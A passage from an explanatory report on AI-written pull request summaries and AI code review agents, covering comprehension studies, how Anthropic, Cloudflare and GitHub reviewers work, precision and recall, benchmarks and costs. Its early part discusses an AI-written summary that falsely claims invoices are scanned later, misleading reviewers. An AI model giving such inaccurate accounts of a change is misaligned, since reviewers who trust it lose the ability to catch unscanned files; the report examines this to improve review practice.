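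Neither result rules out the errors in the table. For whole pull requests, Pham and Ghaleb compared the description with the commit messages, so an agent that mentioned a background scan in both would score well. Comparing the description with the diff is a better test, but the false summary would still look similar to the diff because both are about upload sizes and virus scans.

Human raters can catch a false sentence if they read the code closely. In the study by Crupi and colleagues, raters agreed fairly well about content, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python. This statistic is 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. But rating is slow, and a rater who didn't write the code can check what it does more easily than why somebody wanted it.

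Researchers therefore often use another model as the judge. GPT-4-turbo's content scores agreed with the median human rating with an alpha of 0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python, while the smaller models were useless as judges. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a literature review, lists further studies with strong agreement between models and people. Despite this overall agreement, GPT-4-turbo overrated Java summaries most when people rated them lowest, by 0.63 points. When Crupi and colleagues asked it to judge programs instead of summaries, it accepted half of the wrong ones as correct. GPT-4-turbo is now an old model, and a current one may be stricter.

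All of these methods score the text. Another approach is to test readers' understanding by asking them questions about the code. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) asked eight questions about each feature, including how the application would behave if someone removed a block of code. In the shop's case, a good question would be what happens to a 10-megabyte invoice. Anyone who had relied on the false summary would answer that the shop scans it later. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) left the code visible during its quiz but allowed only two to three minutes, so that participants couldn't put off reading the code until the AI tool was gone.

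A quiz covers only what its writers thought to ask, and a reader's score depends on experience as well as on the summary. An experiment that uses a quiz also needs many participants to detect a modest effect, and most of these experiments have had few.

### What happens to understanding

So far the quizzes give little sign that AI help improves people's understanding of code. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, 15 participants worked on an existing code base, and GitHub Copilot improved their performance but not their comprehension. Those who often stopped to verify its output understood more.

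In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested 35 people on code they had just produced. Each participant wrote one short Java method by hand and another with a chatbot's help, without knowing that a test would follow. The researchers then planted small faults in both, such as a plus changed to a minus. On average, participants found 11% more of the faults in the code they had written themselves and finished 20% sooner. Participants who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

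Other results are mixed. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment with 52 developers in which those who learned an unfamiliar library with AI help scored lower on a quiz. They also cite an experiment with 21 participants that found no major difference.

Most of these participants were using AI to write code, not to summarise it. The results apply to summaries only by analogy, in that both uses spare people work that would have helped them understand the code. A summary might do less harm, since the code is still there to read, or might even help by showing the reader where to start.

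### Directing attention or replacing it

The best argument for pull request summaries is that reviewers can't read every change with equal care. When thousands of changes are waiting, as at Meta, reviewers can use summaries to tell a change to a virus scan from a spelling fix.

*Generative AI for Pull Request Descriptions* (Xiao, Hata and colleagues, 2024) is the largest early study in favour of AI-written descriptions. It compares 18,256 pull requests from 2023, in which an early GitHub tool had written part of the description, with 54,188 others from the same projects. After adjusting for factors such as size and the author's experience, it estimates that the tool cut the time to close a pull request by 19.3 hours and raised the odds of merging by a factor of 1.57. But developers chose when to use the tool, and they may have used it for changes that were easier to accept in ways the adjustment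 missed.

The study also didn't measure whether the summaries were accurate or how much code the reviewers read. A shorter review could mean that the summary helped people understand the change sooner, but it could also mean that they read the summary instead of the change, which would make the review worse.

Layout raises a similar problem. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI Codex, the only one of five agents to use headings and lists often, also had the quickest pull requests and the highest merge rate, at 82.6%. The researchers warn that simpler changes or better code could be the cause. The median Codex pull request closed after 0.02 hours, about a minute, so many developers had probably looked at the code before opening the pull request or didn't review it at all, neither of which has much to do with headings.

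Reviewers say they want explanations but don't rely mainly on them. Respondents to a survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones without further explanation, even when automated checks had passed. The 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) put their own reasoning ahead of tests and explanations when deciding whether to approve AI-written pull requests.

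In the eye-tracking experiment in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), reviewers looked longer at code labelled as written by an LLM, but they didn't review it more thoroughly. Because the experiment tested the effect of a label, it is only indirect evidence of how reviewers treat summaries. A direct test would give half the reviewers a summary with a planted error and record whether they opened the lines that contradicted it.

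Until someone runs that test, teams can at least ask for summaries that are easy to check. The early GitHub tool could link each item in its list of changes to the code, though Xiao and colleagues found that some developers deleted the links, presumably for neatness. Developers also added missing information, most often template text and links to related issues or documents, and sometimes the purpose of the change. An agent can ask the author why they made the change instead of guessing. For the shop's change, a reviewer is more likely to open the code if the summary says "stops scanning invoices over 8 MB" and links to the line than if it gives the sentence about background scanning.

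## How does an agent review a pull request?

A reviewing agent searches a change for faults and reports each one as a finding, usually in a comment attached to a line of code. Language models readily produce findings that sound plausible but are wrong, so much of the processing in current systems goes toward discarding findings before anyone reads them.

Three companies have published accounts of how their AI reviewers work. In each system, something triggers the review, several agents search the code at the same time, and a filter selects which of their findings to post. Anthropic launched Code Review in March 2026 and sells it to other companies. Cloudflare built a reviewer for its own engineers and described it in April 2026. GitHub sells Copilot code review in three tiers, the most thorough of which uses eight reviewing agents.

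### Starting the review

According to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation, companies can set each repository to start a review once when a pull request opens, after every push, or only when someone comments `@claude review`. Reviewing after every push also catches faults that the engineer's fixes introduce, but it requires more reviews. Cloudflare's system reviewed each merge request 2.7 times on average in its first month.

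Next, the system decides how thorough the review should be. Anthropic assigns more agents to large or complex changes. Cloudflare uses a fixed rule. In simplified form, a change of up to 10 lines in no more than 20 files gets a coordinating agent and one general reviewer, and a change of up to 100 lines gets a few specialists. Larger changes get all the specialists, as does any change to a file whose path sounds security-related, such as one in an `auth` folder.

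The online shop's change to its upload limit and virus scan adds or removes seven lines, including those in the Terraform file. Cloudflare's rule would give the change the lightest review unless the invoice code is in a folder whose name triggers a fuller one, even though the change lets unscanned files into the shop's systems. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) describes an optional setting, Adaptive, in which Copilot assesses each pull request's complexity and risk and picks the review tier. Copilot might pick a higher tier because of the change to the virus scan, but engineers can't predict its choice as easily as they can predict a tier based on line count.

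### Gathering the code

Cloudflare first removes files that would only distract the reviewers, such as compressed scripts and lock files (generated lists of exact library versions). It keeps database migrations, which change how a live database is laid out, even if a tool has marked them as generated. The system saves a separate patch file for each remaining changed file, so each reviewer opens only the ones it needs. The description and comments go into a shared file, because copying them into seven prompts would cost seven times as much. For checks against internal engineering standards, Cloudflare starts the agent with short rules and loads the full documents only if the agent needs more context.

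An agent that reads only the diff is fast and cheap, but it would miss the proxy server's 10-megabyte limit, which is in another file. In March 2026 GitHub switched Copilot's reviewer to an agent that can call tools to gather such context. *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (GitHub, 2026) promises better findings and less noise from the change. Anthropic's and Cloudflare's agents can also search the surrounding code.

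Reading more code also reveals faults the author didn't cause. In TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, Anthropic's reviewer found that a type mismatch near the changed code was silently wiping a cache of encryption keys on every sync. Anthropic labels such findings "pre-existing". Cloudflare tells its security reviewer to ignore problems in unchanged code that the merge request doesn't affect, which keeps reviews short but would probably have left that bug unreported.

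The agent usually searches only the repository that contains the pull request. Cloudflare acknowledges that its review agents can flag a change to an interface but can't verify that every service using the interface has been updated to match. GitHub has begun to let Copilot read related repositories, but so far only public ones.

### One prompt or several reviewers

Cloudflare first put a diff into a single prompt and asked a model to find bugs. The model made vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that didn't exist and advised adding error handling to functions that already had it. The company then divided the work among up to seven specialist agents, which cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, internal standards and the instruction files that coding agents read.

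Each specialist's prompt lists what to report and what to ignore, and Cloudflare considers the second list more valuable. The security reviewer, for example, reports hard-coded passwords but ignores risks that require unlikely conditions. Specialisation also saves money, because a cheap model can check documentation while the most capable one judges the combined results.

Cloudflare made several changes at once, including letting its specialists search the code, so its experience doesn't establish how much dividing the review among them helped. Its figures suggest that one specialist does most of the important work. The code quality reviewer produced 6,460 of the 7,425 critical findings that Cloudflare lists by reviewer, or 87%, compared with 484 from security and 65 from performance. (Cloudflare writes that the security reviewer has the highest proportion of critical findings, at 4%, but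 the same figures give 8.6% for code quality.) The other reviewers may still be worth running if they find serious problems that the code quality reviewer would miss.

GitHub has several agents review the same change independently. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GitHub does this because separate runs of one model can spot different bugs, and models from different companies can catch what the others miss. The Lite option uses four reviewers, Balanced uses three, and Max uses eight across three models. In GitHub's tests with a budget of $3 per review, two models together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, while the best single-model arrangement caught 61.3%.

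Using several reviewers doesn't have to cost more than using one. Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026) reports that when GitHub tested a group of reviewers in Lite against the single reviewer it had used before, the cost per review fell by 8%. Presumably each run in the group was much cheaper than a run of the old reviewer.

### Trying to refute each finding

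Anthropic's system checks each finding against how the code behaves before posting it. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of an Anthropic post from October 2026, adds that separate agents vote on each finding and the system posts it only if enough agree. Cloudflare's coordinator drops speculative findings and reads the source code when a finding is uncertain. GitHub's Balanced and Max tiers use an additional agent to check findings, while Lite only counts how many reviewers reported the same problem.

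Suppose an agent reviewing the shop's diff reports this:

> `save_invoice` will crash if a customer submits the form without choosing a file, because it reads `file.size` without checking whether `file` is `None`.

The finding describes the function correctly. The function has no such check, and Python does raise an error when code asks for the size of `None`. What the finding assumes is that `None` can reach the function at all. To test this, the verifying agent searches for everything that calls `save_invoice` and finds two places:

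```
# web/upload.py
file = request.files.get("invoice")
if file is None:
    return error("Please choose a file")
save_invoice(file)

# mail/importer.py
for file in message.attachments:
    save_invoice(file)
```

The website returns an error message before the call if there is no file. The email importer handles attachments one at a time, so an email without attachments never leads to a call. The crash can't happen in the way the finding describes, so the verifier should reject the finding and cite both places.

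Weaker evidence would not justify the rejection. If the verifier had read only the website's code, it could not have ruled out a crash caused by the email importer. A comment that `file` is always present could be out of date, and a passing test suite proves little if no test submits an empty form. The diff does show that the old line also used `file.size`, so even if the crash were real, the pull request would not have introduced it.

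GitHub has published a similar case. A reviewer warned that an application could crash when a product was missing, but another file showed that the application already handled missing products.

The verifier should pass on a finding that describes a real fault. If a reviewer correctly reports that invoices over 8 megabytes go unscanned, the verifier would look for another scan that covers them, perhaps in `store` or in a background job, find none, and pass the finding on.

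An agent can't confirm or refute some findings, for example because the answer depends on a setting in another company's service. A system that posts only confirmed findings will therefore miss some real bugs, but posting everything that hasn't been refuted will produce more false alarms. Anthropic lets customers raise the standard of proof with written instructions. Its documentation suggests requiring a file and line number for any claim about behaviour, so that an agent can't just infer what a function does from its name.

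Running the code can provide stronger evidence than reading it. Here, the verifier could submit an empty form and see what happens. But it would need a working copy of the application, including its database, and the isolation described earlier, because it would be executing code from the pull request. Cloudflare's reviewers read and search instead, and the company says this makes it hard to catch bugs that depend on exact timing. On Anthropic's Claude Code team, the coding agent runs the tests and the build before it opens a pull request, so the reviewers receive code that has already passed both.

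A verifier that uses the same model as the reviewer may repeat the reviewer's mistakes. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026) describes how GitHub addressed this in its command-line coding agent by having a model from a different company critique the first model's work. In one test, the second model found that new code had stopped writing a stored value that three files still read.

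### Combining, ranking and posting

If Cloudflare's security and code quality reviewers both report the unscanned invoices, the coordinator keeps the finding once, in the section where it fits best. It also moves misplaced findings, such as a performance problem reported by the code quality reviewer.

The agent gives each finding a severity. Cloudflare uses "critical" for faults that will cause an outage or that an attacker could exploit, "warning" for measurable regressions or concrete risks, and "suggestion" for other improvements. Anthropic separates "important" bugs, which engineers should fix before merging, from minor "nits". This ranking matters most on pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, where Anthropic's reviewer reports 7.5 issues on average.

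Anthropic posts an overview and attaches inline comments to the relevant lines. The shop's engineer might see one important finding about the missing virus scan and a nit about giving the number 8 a name. The same findings appear in a table beside the pull request's automated checks, in case GitHub rejects a comment because the line has moved. The review's own check always ends with a neutral result, even if the review fails or runs out of time, so it never blocks a merge. The engineer has to read the check's title to tell an unfinished review from a clean one.

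When an engineer pushes a fix, Cloudflare's coordinator receives its earlier comments and closes the threads about problems that are gone. It accepts a reply of "won't fix", but if the engineer replies "I disagree", it reads the justification and either closes the thread or replies with a counterargument. Anthropic's product doesn't respond when an engineer replies to an inline comment.

### Where Cloudflare's system stops being read-only

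Anthropic's Code Review ends with comments. Cloudflare's coordinator also acts on the merge request:

| What the reviewers found | What the system does |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, or only suggestions | Approves |
| Some warnings, but no risk to production | Approves with comments |
| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Withdraws any earlier approval |
| A critical problem or a risk to production | Requests changes, which blocks the merge |

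Each of these actions can change the approval state. Cloudflare deliberately favours approval, so one warning in an otherwise clean merge request doesn't block it. If a human reviewer comments `break glass`, the system approves the change whatever the agents found. Reviewers did this on 288 merge requests (0.6%) in the first month. A team that wanted a read-only version could keep the posted comment and remove the calls that approve, withdraw approval or request changes.

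Anthropic has since added a separate agent for approvals. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports that this agent, Claude Approvals, is in beta and follows a policy that each team writes. A company can also use its own merge rules to make the comments binding. @IT reports that on Anthropic's Claude Code team, an open finding blocks the merge until someone fixes it or closes the thread with a reason.

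### Missed bugs against noise

Every filter discards some real bugs along with the false alarms. A severity threshold removes small problems, for example by allowing at most five nits per review, while a confidence threshold removes doubtful ones. Teams can combine the two. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a folder of scripts where the reviewer should report only problems that are "near-certain and severe".

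Voting makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Suppose four reviewers work independently, and each has a 60% chance of reporting a particular bug and a 20% chance of raising a particular false alarm.

| Reports needed before posting | Chance of posting the bug | Chance of posting the false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 4 | 97% | 59% |
| 2 of 4 | 82% | 18% |
| 3 of 4 | 48% | 3% |
| 4 of 4 | 13% | 0.2% |

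Requiring a second report removes more than two-thirds of the false alarms for a modest loss of bugs, but requiring a third loses more than half of the bugs. In practice the trade-off is probably worse, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so several reviewers can report the same false alarm. Voting also works badly for subtle bugs. A bug that each reviewer has only a 20% chance of spotting is as likely to be voted out as the false alarm in the table. An agent that checks the code could keep such a finding even if only one reviewer reported it, which is a reason to prefer Balanced or Max for risky changes.

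Companies have tended to favour fewer comments. Cloudflare deliberately keeps its average to about 1.2 findings per review. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that the company aimed for thoroughness in 2024 and later learned that developers preferred feedback that helped them move a pull request forward quickly. Developers may prefer this partly because a false alarm annoys them at once, while a missed bug may not surface for months. Anthropic tunes its reviewer with engineers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which don't cover findings the system never posted.

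### Time and cost

| System | Typical time | Typical cost per review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic Code Review | 20 minutes (mean) | $15–25 (mean) |
| Cloudflare, all reviews | 3 minutes 39 seconds (median) | $0.98 (median) |
| Copilot Lite | About 4 minutes (median) | $0.19 (median) |
| Copilot Balanced | About 4 minutes (median) | $1.18 (median) |
| Copilot Max | 12 minutes (median) | $7.90 (median) |

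These costs are only roughly comparable. Anthropic's figure is what customers pay, while Cloudflare's is an internal cost that counts one model as free because Cloudflare hosts it. Pogorelec takes the Copilot figures from GitHub's own tests. Anthropic published its range before it introduced the Quick, Standard and Deep review levels. NDTV Profit's *Claude Ship* reports that the cost now depends on both the level and the size of the change.

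Repeated reviews raise the cost of each merge request. Cloudflare runs an average of 2.7 reviews per merge request at a mean of $1.19 each, for a total of about $3.25. A team that paid Anthropic's earlier prices and reviewed as often would spend roughly $40 to $70. GitHub avoids some of this expense by designing Lite for checks during development and Max for a final pass before merging.

If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, a $20 review has to save 12 minutes of it or prevent $20 of damage. Catching one serious fault in a payment system could cover the cost of hundreds of such reviews. A corrected spelling mistake could hardly justify $20, and Cloudflare's lightest tier, which handles such changes, costs 20 cents on average.

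## How good are the agent's review comments?

Whether a $20 review is worth the money depends on its precision, the share of reported findings that are real, and its recall, the share of real problems that it reports.

Suppose the online shop's agent has posted 400 comments, and senior engineers check them all and find 196 correct. The shop also has a list of 350 known problems in the same pull requests, compiled from human reviews and later bug reports. Each correct comment matches a different problem on the list. The agent's precision is 196 out of 400, or 49%, and its recall is 196 out of 350, or 56%. If checking a comment takes three minutes, the engineers spend 20 hours checking all 400, or about six minutes per correct comment. They spend slightly more than half of the 20 hours on the 204 wrong comments.

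A stricter filter might cut the output to 200 comments, of which 140 are right. Precision rises to 70%, and each real finding takes only 4.3 minutes of checking. But the agent also misses 56 problems it used to catch. Catching those took ten extra hours of checking, or about 11 minutes each, which is worth it if they include a gap in the virus scan but not if they are about variable names.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI weighs this for its own reviewing agent. They want each comment to have a high value on this formula:

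```
P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking
           − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

The last term covers the time a wrong comment wastes beyond the time spent checking it, for example in a needless discussion. If that is two minutes, a correct comment has to save at least 8.2 minutes for the agent to break even at 49% precision, and at least 5.1 minutes at 70%. Even a correct comment can have negative value, for example one about a typo in somebody's private notebook. OpenAI chose to give up some recall for precision because it expects engineers to bypass a noisy reviewer.

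### What each measure can hide

| Measure | What it can hide |
| --- | --- |
| Precision against known problems | Correct comments about problems that nobody had listed, which count as wrong |
| Recall against known problems | False alarms, and any problem missing from the list |
| Share of comments followed by a code change | Correct comments that engineers put off, and needless changes they made to satisfy the agent |
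| Share of comments marked wrong | Every wrong comment that engineers ignored |
| Time to merge | Whether reviewers got faster or less careful |
| Bugs that escape into the merged code | Bugs that nobody has noticed yet |

Measuring precision and recall requires a list of known problems, which takes a lot of work to compile, so companies mostly report measures they can collect automatically.

The number of escaped bugs is the closest measure of whether review achieves its purpose, but it is hard to interpret. It rises with the amount of code, so a team has to count escaped bugs per merged change. Even then, the rate may change because the team altered its tests or its coding agents in the same period. Trębacz and colleagues write that fewer merged pull requests at OpenAI have needed bug fixes afterwards, but they give no figure.

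### What companies report about their own agents

Anthropic reports that its agent now reviews nearly all of its pull requests, and that the share receiving substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%. Engineers mark less than 1% of the agent's findings as incorrect. The agent finds something in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. Anthropic published these figures to launch the product. The rise from 16% to 54% does not measure how many of the comments led to a fix.

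Atlassian, which makes project-tracking and code-hosting software, evaluated its agent, Rovo Dev, for over a year across more than 1,900 of its own repositories. The company reports that the median pull request cycle time fell by 30.8% and that people wrote 35.6% fewer comments. Its post doesn't compare these repositories with similar ones that didn't use the agent, so other changes during that time may account for part of these decreases.

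Engineers at Atlassian changed the code after 38.7% of the agent's comments, compared with 44.45% of human comments. Atlassian trained a filter in the system on more than 50,000 earlier comments to predict which ones lead to a code change, so the 38.7% partly measures how well the filter predicts engineers' behaviour. Such a filter may favour comments about small, easy fixes over awkward questions about the design, even when the questions matter more.

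At OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7% of the review agent's comments, according to Trębacz and colleagues. The rate is 53% for pull requests that people wrote and 46% for those written entirely by OpenAI's cloud coding agent. The agent might be worse at reviewing machine-written code, or the people responsible for that code might be less inclined to fix it.

### CodeRabbit's 49%

The best-known outside figures come from Martian, a research lab that runs a public benchmark of reviewing agents. Press coverage of its results for January and February 2026 gave CodeRabbit, a widely used agent, a precision of about 49%. CodeRabbit announced that it had come first with an F1 score of 51.2%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is low if either is low. CodeAnt AI, a competitor, announced that it had come third with 51.7%, which is higher than CodeRabbit's score, so the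 two companies can't have been quoting the same table.

The results have since improved. *Greptile Ranks #1 on Martian's AI Code Review Benchmark* (Butler, 2026) reports that CodeRabbit had a precision of 64.9% and a recall of 51.6% on 30 July 2026. Greptile, which published the article, ranked first with a precision of 76.2% and a recall of 50.6%. If each comment takes three minutes to check, that is 4.6 minutes of checking per success for CodeRabbit and 3.9 for Greptile.

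However, these aren't precision and recall in the usual sense. This part of the benchmark follows public pull requests, extracts the actionable suggestions from an agent's comments, and looks at what developers change afterwards. "Precision" is the share of suggestions that match a later change, and "recall" is the share of later changes that the agent had suggested. Qodo's *AI Code Review Benchmarks* points out that Martian itself calls its online measures proxies, because nobody knows how many bugs the pull requests contained. Martian also warns against comparing tools directly, since each one works on a different mix of projects. (Qodo sells a rival product and runs its own benchmark, in which its product came first.)

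The agent's own suggestions can also inflate the recall figure. When a developer makes a change because the agent suggested it, the change adds to both the agent's successes and the total they are divided by. If nobody else reviewed the code, an agent could score close to 100% while missing most of the bugs. For the same reason, CodeRabbit's claim that it finds more real bugs than any other tool doesn't follow from these results.

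Martian also has a fixed test in which every tool reviews the same 50 pull requests, with 173 reference comments as the answer key. GitLab reports that its Duo agent had a precision of 45.2% and a recall of 51.8% on this test in June 2026, which put it fifth of 20 tools. Precision and recall are much closer to their ordinary meanings here, although Qodo notes that the answer key is incomplete, so some comments counted as wrong may be right.

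### How "under 1% wrong" and "about half right" can both be true

Anthropic's and CodeRabbit's figures describe different products and measure different things. Either difference alone means that both figures could be accurate.

If nobody marks a comment as incorrect, that is only weak evidence that anyone agreed with it. In the shop example, 204 of the 400 comments are wrong. If engineers mark three of those and scroll past the other 201, only 0.75% of comments are "marked incorrect", although precision is 49%. Engineers may well do this, since marking a comment takes effort and brings them little benefit. Jellyfish's *The Real Impact of AI Code Review Agents* analyzed 1,000 reviews at 400 companies in mid-2025 and found that people responded to only 56% of the agents' reviews.

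The 49% on Martian's online measure may also understate how many comments are correct. A developer may leave the code alone because a comment is right but trivial, or because the fix is due in another pull request, so an agent whose comments were all correct could still score 49%. At Atlassian, even human comments led to a change less than half the time, which doesn't mean that most of them were wrong.

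So the true precision of either product could be far from its reported figure. A team can get a better estimate for its own agent by having an engineer check a random sample of comments, including those everyone ignored. With a sample of 100 comments and a precision of around half, the estimate would usually be within about ten percentage points of the true figure.

### Tests against known problems

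Academic and industrial researchers have built benchmarks with more careful answer keys. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) started with bugs that open-source Python projects later fixed. They used the version history to find the pull request that introduced each bug, then asked agents to review that pull request. Their main test has 174 bugs.

In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) turned each of 234 human review comments into an automated test that fails on the original code and passes once the problem is fixed. A coding agent then revised the code using the reviewing agent's comments, and the test checked whether the problem was gone. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) introduces a reviewing tool of the same name and compares it with two others against 1,505 reference comments.

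| Source | System | Known problems caught | Comments right or useful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pereira and colleagues | Gemini Code Assist, a Google product | 8.1% | 78.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Code, Codex, Devin and PR-Agent | 20–32% each | 84% of a sample of 92 |
| *OpenCodeReview* | Its own tool | 12–20% | 25–38% |
| *OpenCodeReview* | Claude Code, depending on the model | 13–29% | 7–16% |
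| *OpenCodeReview* | Codex | 5% | 28% |

The last column runs from 7% to 84% mostly because the studies defined a good comment differently. *OpenCodeReview* gave credit only for comments that matched the reference set, so a correct comment about anything else lowered the score. Pereira and colleagues had language models judge usefulness, with lenient instructions to class a comment as valid unless it seemed really annoying or unhelpful. Zhang and colleagues had two people inspect each comment, which is more convincing, but the comments came from only six pull requests.

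The Gemini result shows why a team needs both columns. Gemini missed more than nine in ten of the known bugs, but more than three-quarters of its comments were useful, so somebody who read only the comments would think it was a good reviewer.

The best systems that Pereira and colleagues tested caught about a third. These were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, each of which had to criticise and revise its own review before submitting it. They were given only the diff and the pull request's description, and couldn't search the project or run code. Trębacz and colleagues found that giving GPT-5 both abilities helped it catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms, so the benchmark probably underestimates what current products can do.

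The scores in Zhang and colleagues' test are also too low because a comment can identify the right problem but fail by suggesting a different fix. In one case, a human reviewer wanted to replace a text field that had a maximum length with one that didn't. Claude Code noticed the same limit but suggested raising it, so the revised code failed the test. The human reviewers' score of 100% isn't a fair comparison. It was guaranteed, because the researchers kept only problems that a coding agent could fix from the human comment. A second person reviewing the same code independently would also have missed some of the problems the first one raised.

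Even so, the four tools together dealt with only 41.5% of the problems. Posting more comments caught more problems, but inefficiently. Claude Code posted 1,336 comments and passed 75 tests, or one for every 18 comments, while Codex posted 324 and passed 47, or one for every seven. If checking a comment takes three minutes, that is 53 minutes for each human-raised problem Claude Code caught and 21 minutes for each one Codex caught. Both figures overstate the time spent per useful comment, because many of the other comments were useful too.

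Filtering an agent's comments reduces noise but loses some real bugs, while a better reviewer can catch more bugs with less noise. The first version of *CR-Bench* (2026) concluded that having a model reconsider its review caught more bugs but added many poor comments. In the second version, the same step raised both the detection rate and the share of useful comments for all four models.

None of these studies can establish exactly what counts as a correct comment. When three experienced developers classified 60 comments for Pereira and colleagues, agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. The judge model's classification matched the majority's for 71.7% of the comments. Two careful engineers at the shop could therefore check the same 400 comments and get noticeably different precision figures.

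### What happens in ordinary projects

Field studies from 2025 found that people acted on far fewer comments than the companies' own figures suggest. In Jellyfish's data, 18% of agent reviews seemed to lead to a change. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites a large analysis in which developers addressed 60% of human comments but between 0.9% and 19.2% of agents' comments, depending on the agent.

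Part of the gap with OpenAI's 52.7% and Martian's 65% to 76% may be real progress, because the products have changed a lot since mid-2025. The counting methods also differ. Jellyfish counted whole reviews and used a language model to decide whether each had led to a change, whereas Martian first excludes comments with no actionable suggestion. A company that builds its own agent can also tune it to its engineers' habits.

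Chowdhury and colleagues looked at what happened to pull requests written by coding agents. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 that only bots had commented on, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. The researchers argue that noisy comments contribute to abandonment, because in 60.2% of the 98 abandoned bot-only cases, fewer than a third of the comments mentioned anything serious. But they didn't measure noise in the merged pull requests, so they can't show that the abandoned ones had noisier comments. A simpler explanation is that people don't bother to review a pull request they don't intend to merge. Several of the bots also appear to be conventional security scanners, so the result is not only about language models.

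*On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, 2026) analysed 7,416 bot comments on 4,532 pull requests. Pull requests with more bot comments took longer to resolve, and the comments on them were of lower average quality. The comments may not have caused the delay, because large or troubled changes would attract more comments and take longer anyway. The lower quality is easier to explain, since an agent that has already reported the obvious problems has only doubtful ones left to add.

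### Fewer human comments

Atlassian presents the 35.6% fall in human comments as reduced workload, which is correct if the agent now makes the routine comments that people used to make. But reviewers may instead be looking less closely because they see that the agent has already reviewed the code. The shorter cycle time is consistent with either explanation.

A team could distinguish between these explanations by sorting the comments by subject. Suppose its reviewers used to write 100 comments a week, 50 about missing checks and naming and 50 about design, and now write 64. If they still write 50 about design, the agent has probably taken over routine work. If they write only 32 about design, they are probably reading less carefully, unless the agent has started to raise the same design problems. Atlassian's post doesn't sort the comments by subject or report how many bugs escaped, so it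 doesn't show which explanation is right.

People still seem to be reviewing code in public projects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agent-written pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, while the share for human-written ones stayed at about 14%. Projects that skip reviews seem to choose by risk, as they skip review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but 25% of their bug fixes. These figures don't measure how carefully anyone read the code.

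### Which kinds of problem agents catch

Agents do best on faults that are visible in the changed lines. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the tools were most successful with robustness problems, such as unusual inputs that crash a program, and with incorrect behaviour. Three of the four tools passed 38.1% of the tests that ran the code. Logic errors make up 82.8% of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2, so its headline result of about a third mainly reflects how well agents handle logic errors.

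The stronger models caught high-severity bugs more often than medium-severity ones. With the self-criticism step, GPT-5.2 caught 45.8% of high-severity bugs and 27.0% of medium-severity ones, and GPT-5-mini caught 48.8% and 26.0%. The two smaller models showed no clear difference. An overall detection rate can therefore understate the value of a reviewer that mostly misses less serious bugs, although GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini each still missed more than half of the high-severity ones.

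There is much less evidence about security. Zhang and colleagues found that the tools devoted about the same proportion of their comments to security as people did, but that doesn't show whether the tools found the right problems. In CR-Bench-v2, all the categories other than logic together contain only about 30 of the 174 bugs. A company that wants an agent mainly to catch security holes would have to test it on holes previously found in the company's own code.

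Bug benchmarks leave out style because engineers disagree about it and conventional tools can enforce most of it. Results on maintainability, which covers readability and consistency with the rest of the project, are mixed. At Atlassian, readability and maintainability were among the kinds of agent comment that engineers acted on most often. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the tools dealt with only 7.9% to 27.0% of the maintainability problems that human reviewers had raised. These results are compatible, because an agent may make a few easily fixed suggestions about maintainability and miss most of what a person would have mentioned.

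The tools also did badly on design and documentation, and they commented on both much less often than people did. Finding these problems often takes knowledge that isn't in the diff. In one case, a reviewer on a machine-learning project asked the author to detect Google's Colab service by reading an environment variable, as the project already did elsewhere. An outsider would notice no fault in the author's version. Zhang and colleagues suggest writing such conventions down in a file that agents can read. That would probably help less with design questions, such as whether the shop should keep separate upload limits in its application and its proxy server.

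## How does an agent propose tests that it cannot commit?

When an agent leaves a comment reporting a fault, an engineer has to work out whether the fault exists. A test can demonstrate it by running part of the application and comparing the result with an expected value. A test is a short program that anyone can run, but a pass shows only that the code produces the expected value, so somebody still has to check that this value is right.

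### From reading the code to a suggestion

Suppose the online shop takes 10% off orders of $100 or more, and an agent is looking for gaps in the tests of its pricing code. The agent reads the code and the existing tests, partly to copy the tests' style, and drafts a new test. Then it adds the test to a disposable copy of the project, builds the copy, and runs the test. If the build fails, the agent reads the error message and tries again.

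A test that passes once may be flaky, meaning it can both pass and fail on the same code, for example because it depends on the time of day. The agent therefore runs the test several times and checks that it adds something the existing tests lack. It then hands over the test as a comment or a patch, along with the results of the runs.

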